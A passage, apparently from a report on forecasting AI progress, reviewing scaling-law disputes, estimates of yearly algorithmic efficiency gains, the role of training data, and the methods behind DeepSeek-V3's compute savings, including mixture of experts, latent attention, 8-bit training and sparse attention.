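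Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate from zero over the first 1.57 billion tokens of training for every model. Small models were still in this warm-up period when they should have been finishing, so they needed extra text to get past it. Large models didn't, so data seemed to matter less as models grew. The batch size was also too large for small models and would have left them only a few hundred steps to learn.

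Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed more of the difference to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up much of a small model. When Pearce and Song left the same parameters out of the Chinchilla formula and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each, and got 0.49 counting every parameter and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings. They did not examine the warm-up, which may be why they explained Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73 but not the raw 0.88.

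### Was the gain findable or hidden?

None of these mistakes concerned the architecture. A believer in predictability can fairly say that ordinary measurement was enough to find the gain. Each of Porian and colleagues' main experiments took between 1.5 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Gopher's compute. One A100 running at its rated speed could do that in less than two weeks. An outside group could have afforded such an experiment in 2020, but would have needed to know what to look for.

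Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed in the original paper that their laws could not all hold forever. Their rule added data so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They put this breaking point at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, to within a factor of ten, and guessed that it might mark the best a transformer could do. Gopher's budget of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP fell within that range. Under their formula for avoiding overfitting (fitting the training text too closely), data would also have to grow as C^0.54, close to the equal growth that Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended.

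The pessimist can reply that nobody publicly followed up the clue for two years, although the possible savings were enormous. Common practice helped hide the error, because comparing large models that were all trained on about 300 billion tokens couldn't show the effect of training on 1.4 trillion. The curve through those models would still have looked smooth, and a forecaster who extended it would have underestimated Chinchilla's performance.

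Recent experiments support this worry. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested scaling laws fitted only to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters. On runs with other ratios, laws of Chinchilla's form explained an average of 78% of the variation in loss, and laws of Kaplan's form explained 50%.

The pessimist's case is more about a shared recipe than a shared architecture. Developers used the same proportions, which removed the variation that would have exposed the mistake. The shared architecture helped, because it made the mistake easy to check and let other developers apply the correction without redesigning anything. A monitor looking for the next such gain should therefore watch small experiments that depart from common practice, as well as the leading models. In this case, outsiders did not have to uncover the gain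 themselves because DeepMind published the result.

### How far a forecast can reach

Forecasts get less reliable the further they go beyond the test runs, even when the training recipe stays the same. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows the range of uncertainty widening with this distance, and warns that a change in the data or the optimiser can alter the curve itself. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows how an error in one test run affects the forecast. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to three runs that each use ten times as much compute as the last. A 1% error in the largest run's loss then becomes an error of about 1.8% in the forecast for a run 100 times larger still.

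The Chinchilla formula forecasts rather poorly by this standard. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the smaller runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' own data. It predicted the larger runs badly, and its predictions worsened as the gap in compute grew. A better formula may help. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's formulas, and its error on runs far from the fitted data was about a sixth of Chinchilla's in one test but only about 6% lower in another.

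Careful tuning probably explains part of why OpenAI and Marin did so well. Porian and colleagues found that their loss curve extrapolated well once they had tuned the settings for each model size, and poorly in their other set-ups. To check the curve, they trained a model with 901 million parameters, and its loss fell on the predicted trend. OpenAI likewise built its training methods to behave the same way at every scale. The predictability of a transformer therefore depends partly on the developer's skill, and an outsider who fits a curve to a mix of published models should expect larger errors.

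Even an accurate loss forecast may be a poor guide to a model's abilities. The Delphi model whose loss Marin predicted to within 0.2% scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a standard scaling law fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP underestimated this score by 13 percentage points, about half its true value. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the target model's compute, reduced the error by only one point.

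Small models get almost every problem wrong, so their scores show no trend to extend. The Stanford researchers gave the models hints that made the problems easier. Small models then scored above zero, and the forecast from models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP came within 3 points of the actual score. Across three benchmarks and several families of models, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

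Other results are mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores depend on pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) was more successful, with an average error below 3 points. But its target models used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest test runs. It also fitted the curve only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance, and an ability is much easier to forecast when small models already have it.

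### Do all architectures share a slope?

If every good architecture had the same exponent, a new one could only shift the curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published scaling laws and found that nearly all have a compute exponent of about 0.05 when fitted without a floor. This agreement is weaker evidence for a shared exponent than it seems, since most of the field studies transformers. Exponents from different papers are also hard to compare because they depend on the fitting method. Subtracting a floor raises the exponent to about 0.1 in Porian and colleagues' data and about 0.15 in Chinchilla's.

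The LSTM's curve was flatter than the transformer's, so the slope can differ between architectures. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM models reached a lower loss for the same compute, though that alone doesn't mean their curve is steeper.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from within the transformer family. It found that some design changes steepen the curve, contrary to what most researchers had assumed. Model growth, which enlarges the network during training, had the largest effect. With about one-twentieth of the compute, the paper's 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set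 of benchmarks. That figure overstates the method's benefit, since GPT-3 dates from 2020 and the comparison includes other improvements made since then. The change in slope matters more for forecasting. If it persists in much larger runs, anyone who keeps using the old exponent will underestimate each new model by more than the last, even though the model is still a kind of transformer.

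## The efficiency trend as estimated from public models

Most estimates of the overall rate of efficiency improvement come from people outside the leading companies, who infer it from the training compute, measured performance and release dates of released models. The best-known estimate is a factor of about 3 a year, but others range from under 2 to 60, partly because they measure different things.

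### Adding time to a scaling law

*Algorithmic progress in language models* gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and used the 231 that had a known parameter count, a known training data size and a comparable test score. The tests measured how well each model predicted two standard kinds of text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank collection.

The method starts from the Chinchilla formula, with N parameters and D training tokens. It then assumes that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both grow exponentially with time:

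effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

loss = A / (effective N)^α + B / (effective D)^β

The researchers fitted the constants to the published losses. They left out the irreducible loss because their data were too noisy to estimate it precisely.

If the fit shows that, with model size and the amount of training text held fixed, a year of newer methods lowers the loss as much as doubling the data would, then effective data doubles every 12 months. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up. If effective parameters double every 24 months, effective compute therefore doubles every 1 / (1/12 + 1/24) = 8 months.

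Efficiency doubled every 8.4 months by the main estimate, or grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more to progress than efficiency did.

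Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold gain, between two models in the data. That would have required training an early design with an enormous amount of compute. The researchers also warn against concluding that a tiny modern model could match a very large old one, since many improvements may do little at small scale.

The first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6, which matches the older interval. The report's readers could reasonably think the study had ruled out a factor of 10 a year, although the later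 interval includes it.

The trend is a straight line on a chart because the formula allows only one constant rate for the whole period, so the straight line is not evidence that progress is predictable. The researchers separately tested for a change in the rate at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, and only slightly faster after the other dates. The 2017 result may reflect the transformer, which Google published that year, but the researchers did not consider it strong evidence of a speed-up. They estimated that the transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate.

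### Efficient developers may use less compute

The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally efficient. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can distort the result. If two companies' models have the same loss, but one company has excellent methods and little data while the other has poor methods and a lot of data, a fit that ignores the difference in methods will show no benefit from the extra data. When the benefit of data is underestimated, a year's fall in loss looks equivalent to a huge increase in data, so the estimated rate of progress is too high.

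The fit can also underestimate the rate of progress. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the fit will attribute to data some of the gains that came from methods. Whitfill thinks the bias could go in either direction. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when the correlation between efficiency and data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

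Some evidence suggests that the estimated trend is overstated. Experiments with fixed methods put the exponent for data at about 0.37, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, this difference would make the estimated growth rate nine times too high. Because growth compounds, the corrected annual improvement would be a factor of 3^(1/9), or only about 13%.

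That is probably too pessimistic. The 0.37 exponent comes from a formula with a floor and the 0.04 exponent from one without, and leaving out the floor alone lowers an exponent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that adding a floor barely changed the halving time. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Still, in the Epoch AI newsletter essay, Anson Ho, the first author of the criticised paper, called Whitfill's argument a potentially devastating rebuttal.

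### From text prediction to capability

One way around the problem is to measure the effect of compute only among models that share the same methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this, and also uses a broad measure of capability instead of text prediction.

The researchers first needed a way to compare models that had been evaluated on different benchmarks. Their formula assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the difficulty. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

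They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they looked at families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at several sizes. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so the same capability needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, less compute each year.

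Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The choice of family matters a great deal:

| Family | k | Annual efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A low k means a smaller estimated effect of compute, so more of the improvement is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. All twelve models are transformers from the same company, yet the estimated effect of compute varies by two-thirds. Some of that variation may be noise, but it suggests that the slope can't be inferred from the architecture alone.

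### Unequal developers

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) allow efficiency to differ between developers. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions. Their regression separates the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's lasting advantage, and factors specific to each model.

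Shared progress multiplied efficiency by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or slightly more than threefold a year. The differences between developers were much larger, with some up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even after adjusting for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so a company with a tenfold advantage would hardly stand out.

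This spread overstates the real differences in efficiency. Microsoft had the largest estimated advantage, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers. It trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text, meaning text written by other models, and the usual compute count leaves out the compute used to produce that text. The regression also can't distinguish a generally better model from one tuned for exam questions.

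Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the most capable models' performance to compute, which supports forecasting from compute. But the most capable recent model in their dataset was GPT-4.5. OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model that ranks well above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, so the finding does not quite cover the top of the field.

### Catching up with an existing model

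Fitting a formula averages over many levels of performance. As *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out, this requires a lot of data and a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true. A simpler approach is to choose a level of capability, find the least compute that anyone has used to reach it so far, and see how fast that figure falls.

Aaron Scher estimated this trend in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index of ten benchmarks and fitted a separate line for the compute needed to reach each level of the index. The required compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on an average that gave more weight to levels with better data. Taking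 other evidence into account, Scher guessed that it fell 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can distill existing models and already knows the result is possible. The catch-up rate is most useful for estimating how soon a small group could reproduce a dangerous capability, but it is a poor guide to how much better the next leading model will be.

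Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result was mainly due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people think their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a capability level, the next ordinary model to reach it will look like a breakthrough. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah accepted that the two models were not the main cause.

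Shah still thought the method was unreliable. The trend lines for individual performance levels showed the compute needed falling by anywhere from 2-fold to 30,000-fold per year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one level about a week after Grok 3 with much less estimated compute, but it is implausible that the field became several times more efficient in that week. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million, times per year.

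The method also selects the lowest compute figures, so it favors underestimates. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200 because a few database entries were wrong. Later models are more likely to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

Scher and Shah disagreed more about the method than about the future. Scher predicted that by September 2026 the most efficient developer would need 20 times less compute to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier, and Shah predicted about 13 times less.

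| Estimate | What falls over time | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute to predict standard texts equally well | 2012–2023 | About 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to match a broad capability score, judged from frontier models | Models up to 2025 | About 6 (1 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Compute to match an exam score, averaged over developers | 2022–2025 | A little over 3 |
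| MIRI | Least compute anyone has used to match an earlier model | 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 |

The rates of 3 and 57 can both be right. A new method might help the leading developers only slightly while letting others reproduce last year's leading results with very little compute.

### How much of the progress is better data?

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho suggests that some gains grow with compute, as the transformer's did, and that much of the rest may come from better data.

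Beren Millidge had argued for the second explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers once trained models on messy web pages and now train them on carefully filtered text, much of it synthetic and aimed at the tasks they want the models to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and according to Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

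Improvements in training text explain the fast benchmark trends better than they explain the older trend of 3× a year. Exercises and textbook-style explanations should help a model answer exam questions, but they probably do less to help it predict Wikipedia articles. *Algorithmic progress in language models* couldn't separate better text from better use of the same text, because its formula counts both as extra effective data.

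For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, which holds about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained filter selected useful pages. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

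At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7. Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data. Because the gains multiply, a logarithmic scale is suitable for comparing them, and on that scale data accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 recipe and data improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times would give 44 times, overstating the total about threefold. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in benchmark scores need not multiply in compute efficiency.

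The choice of benchmark also affects what counts as better data. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks mostly reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. A test of programming might have ranked the collections differently.

Their models were also very small. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less in large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They add that many design changes were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing instability or saving memory. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP measures almost none of that benefit.

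The experiment is also limited as evidence about architecture because it starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and so leaves out the largest measured architectural gain. It supports the view that data mattered more than architecture while architecture stayed roughly the same, but it doesn't show that the next architectural change will be small. Millidge also thought architecture was starting to matter more in 2025, citing new designs from DeepSeek and Google and a new optimiser, Muon.

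If the gains come mostly from improvements in data, they are still hard to monitor. Someone who reads every paper on new architectures could miss most of the ordinary yearly improvement. Open weights don't help much, since they don't include the training data. Spending on data suppliers is easier to observe, but it measures a company's effort, not how well that effort works.

### What the estimates require

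Training compute is the hardest input to get. *Algorithmic progress in language models* relied on models from a time when researchers routinely published parameter counts and amounts of data. Estimates for recent closed models involve much more guesswork. According to 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than outsiders had tended to assume. If an outsider's estimate is three times too high, the model will seem a third as efficient as it is. Overestimating by the same factor every year would not affect the trend, but overestimating by a growing factor would hide some of the progress.

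The usual figures also leave out most of the compute that developers use after pretraining. Ho could not find enough public data to estimate a trend for that part. Anyone who credits a reasoning model's higher scores to its pretraining compute alone will overstate the efficiency gain.

The second requirement is a measure of performance that lasts. A combined index lasts longer than any one benchmark, but its single number hides differences between models. For example, Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than Ho and colleagues' scale predicted, and worse on one about recognising places in images. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four measures of capability. The fourth, which showed none, came from a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.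 Developers may not have trained for those conditions.

A shared architecture helps with the third requirement, a known relation between compute and performance. Ho and colleagues could apply a slope from Llama models to other developers' models only because those were also transformers. If a company adopted a design with a steeper slope, the Llama slope would no longer apply to its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual formula is misspecified even without a new architecture, because past gains have depended so much on scale.

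As of late 2026, the estimate of 3× a year is best read as a historical average for pretraining up to 2023, and it does not cover reasoning models. The estimate of 6× covers some of them, but its slope comes from Llama models more than two years old. Scher's range remains useful for judging how quickly others can copy a capability, especially with openly released models, whose compute is easier to estimate. In early 2026, Ho's best guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining, was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

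More recent work has not narrowed the range much. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that estimates still differed by a factor of ten. The paper models whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration without more chips. This happened in none of the simulations where efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth, and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth. Better data on the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

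### Can a smooth average hide a jump?

A threefold efficiency gain every year for nine years multiplies to about 20,000. So does a 1.8-fold gain every year plus a single hundredfold jump. The start and end points alone can't distinguish these histories, and the formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* would fit the same straight line to both. If the second history is correct, a forecast of threefold gains each year will be too high in most years and far too low in the year of the next jump.

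More frequent measurements make it easier to detect a change in the pace of improvement. Ho and colleagues simulated capabilities suddenly improving twice as fast, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months when noise was moderate. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. They recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further investigation.

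The real acceleration of April 2024 was a factor of 1.95, just below the preset alarm threshold of 2. A forecaster who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models.

A large jump in the capability of released models would probably show up within months. A jump in efficiency is easier to miss, because a company can use it to save money instead of building a stronger model. If outsiders then estimate the new model's training compute from its performance, they will assume that it took as much to train as older models of the same quality, and their data will show no efficiency gain.

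## DeepSeek: efficiency gains within the transformer

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. It was still a transformer, and two of the three methods behind its efficiency had been public for months. Even so, it surprised many observers, and a month later it contributed to the largest one-day loss of market value by any company up to then.

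### What each method saves

The first method is mixture of experts. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through the same small network in each layer. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most layers of DeepSeek-V3 replace this network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and picks the best eight, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion.

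A router can send nearly every token to the same few experts, so that the rest learn little. Developers usually prevented this by adding a penalty to the training loss, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on adjusting each expert's score, lowering it slightly when the expert is overloaded and raising it slightly when the expert is underused. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks but not how much their outputs count.

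The second method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model is running. While writing text, a transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek-V3 runs 128 attention operations side by side in each layer, and each operation has a key and a value of 128 numbers each. Storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek-V3 reduces this by a factor of about 57 by storing a compressed list of 512 numbers and another 64 that carry the token's position. It works out the keys and values from these.

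Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, this comes to about 70 kilobytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure, and 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 would need 9 gigabytes and Llama 66 gigabytes.

The third method is 8-bit arithmetic. Developers normally trained large models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, and one unusually large value can push nearby small values towards zero. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups to limit this effect. They also found that their chips added 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so they moved the running totals into more precise arithmetic at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25%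 of the loss from 16-bit training.

A count of training operations reflects only the gain from mixture of experts. Latent attention mostly saves memory, and 8-bit arithmetic makes each operation faster without reducing the number of operations.

### From chip hours to operations

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Many people took this now-famous figure for the whole cost of the model, but DeepSeek's report says plainly that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

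Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, about 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's model, but hours on different chips are not directly comparable. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with less than half the bandwidth between neighbouring chips, to comply with US export rules. However, DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic allowed more computation per chip-hour.

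Comparing operations is safer. Zhao and colleagues give the training operations per token for both models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Llama's total compute, and dividing that by its operations per token gives the implied number of training tokens.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Operations per token | 2.50 × 10^11 | 2.45 × 10^12 |
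| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15.5 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| Operations per chip per second | 3.7 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 |

The ratio of compute is about 10. (The simpler 6ND rule gives DeepSeek-V3 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and a ratio of 11.6, because it leaves out part of the work of attention.)

The last row of the table shows that each of DeepSeek's chips performed only slightly more operations per second than each of Meta's, despite the 8-bit arithmetic. Nearly all of the saving in hours therefore came from needing fewer operations. Communication between chips probably offset much of the speedup that 8-bit arithmetic offered. Tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts, which would have taken about as long as the computation itself if DeepSeek's engineers hadn't overlapped the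 two. Even with the overlap, they had to set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

Sanderson and colleagues mention that some people doubted DeepSeek's training figures. The rate in the same row is close to Meta's, which suggests that the reported hours are about right for a model of this size trained on this much text. Anyone can count the parameters in the released weights, but readers have to trust DeepSeek's report of the number of tokens.

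### How large was the gain?

A tenfold saving in compute is a tenfold gain in efficiency only if the two models are equally good. They were nearly equal at predicting a standard collection of text. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.548 bits per byte and Llama 0.542 (lower is better), so the gain by that measure was slightly less than tenfold. DeepSeek-V3 was ahead on most exam, mathematics and programming tests, for instance by 64.4 to 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, so the gain by those measures was larger. Some of that lead must come from data, since DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text.

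The measured gain from another of DeepSeek's methods depended heavily on the test used. The company trained DeepSeek-V3 to predict the token after next as well as the next one. In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, this barely changed the text-prediction score, from 0.658 to 0.657, but raised the score on the HumanEval programming test from 44.5 to 53.7.

The comparison with Llama also flatters DeepSeek. Meta had chosen a standard dense transformer and credited its progress mainly to better data and larger scale, so any competent mixture-of-experts model would look good beside it. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner estimate by comparing mixture-of-experts models with DeepSeek's own dense ones. A 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model matched a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, with about 40% of the compute,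 a 2.5-fold gain. In a preliminary test, a 145-billion-parameter model matched a dense 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the compute, a 3.5-fold gain.

These two results are consistent with the gain growing with scale, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend. Sanderson and colleagues prefer a figure of 7, from Google's earlier Switch Transformer. On a logarithmic scale, a 3.5- to 7-fold gain would account for between half and 85% of the tenfold difference between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. Better data, better training settings and Llama's inefficiencies could explain the rest.

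### Was it on trend?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs, and that what was new was a Chinese company reaching it first. At first sight, the numbers don't fit this claim, because Llama 3.1 405B had come out only five months earlier. Even if efficiency improves tenfold a year, five months should bring a gain of about 2.6 times, not 10.

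But Meta had also chosen not to use mixture of experts. Multiplying 2.6 by the 3.5 that Dai and colleagues had measured gives about 9. This estimate is rough and counts some progress twice, because the adoption of mixture of experts is part of the yearly trend. If the trend were threefold a year, the product would be only 5.5. Still, the difference between Llama and DeepSeek-V3 can be accounted for without a large unexplained advance, so Amodei seems to have been broadly right about the size of the gain.

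DeepSeek had been publishing its methods all along, so the other reading, that export controls and a preoccupation with US companies hid the gain, is too strong. Mixture of experts goes back to 1991, and researchers had used it in large language models for several years. Dai and colleagues described DeepSeek's version in January 2024, 11 months before DeepSeek-V3, and released the weights of the 16-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V2 followed in May with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them in use for any token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that it also introduced latent attention. Of the three main methods, only 8-bit training at this scale was new in DeepSeek-V3 that December. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, but according to Zhao and colleagues no open large model had used it.

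Export controls made it misleading to rank developers by how many chips they used, which would have put DeepSeek far down the list. DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 chips. Its network layout could in theory have connected 16,384, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints held the number to just over two thousand. The controls also influenced the design. The links between chips were slow, so DeepSeek limited its router to choosing experts on at most four machines, which reduced the traffic.

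According to the Epoch AI essay on this case, DeepSeek-V3's most important methods work best at large scale, so restrictions on hardware will slow the discovery of others like them. DeepSeek's practice is only partly consistent with that. Its engineers tested each method extensively on small models, tuned it briefly on larger ones, and then combined the methods in a single full training run. The gain may have been largest at full scale, but the engineers were able to find it with smaller models.

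On 27 January 2025, a month after the release of DeepSeek-V3 and a week after that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. Investors apparently feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. In a passage that the Epoch AI essay quotes, Amodei argues the opposite, that companies put the savings into training smarter models and end up spending more. The fall came a year after the paper that contained the largest of the three gains in training compute, so share prices are a poor way to detect efficiency gains.

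### How sparse attention picks its tokens

DeepSeek-V3 still compared each token with every earlier one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a way to avoid most of this work, which DeepSeek first released in an experimental model in September 2025. Before each attention operation, a small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token a score:

score = w₁ × max(0, q₁ · k) + w₂ × max(0, q₂ · k) + …

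Each q is a short list of numbers computed from the current token, and k is another computed from the earlier token. Each product of a q and k measures how well the two match, with negative products set to zero. The weights w also depend on the current token. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies full attention only to those. For the last token in a text of 128,000 tokens, this leaves out 98.4% of the earlier tokens.

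DeepSeek was able to modify an existing model instead of training a new one. It first froze the model and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the weights given by full attention. It then trained the two together on another 944 billion tokens so that the model could adapt to using only the selected tokens. In independent tests on long texts it had not seen, the modified model matched or beat its predecessor, scoring four points higher on one benchmark.

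The computation needed for selection still grows with the square of the text's length, because the indexer has to score every earlier token for each new one. For a text of 128,000 tokens, it computes about 8.2 billion scores in each layer, while the attention that follows makes at most 262 million comparisons. Doubling the length quadruples the number of scores but only doubles the number of comparisons. The method still saves computation because the indexer is small and can run in 8-bit arithmetic, so each score takes very little compute.

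On long enough texts, though, the indexer takes more time than attention itself. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, timed both steps for a model generating text. Attention took about 0.1 milliseconds per layer at every length, while the indexer took longer as the text grew.

| Length of text (tokens) | Indexer's share of the time |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 26% |
| 128,000 | 61% |
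| 1 million | 90% |

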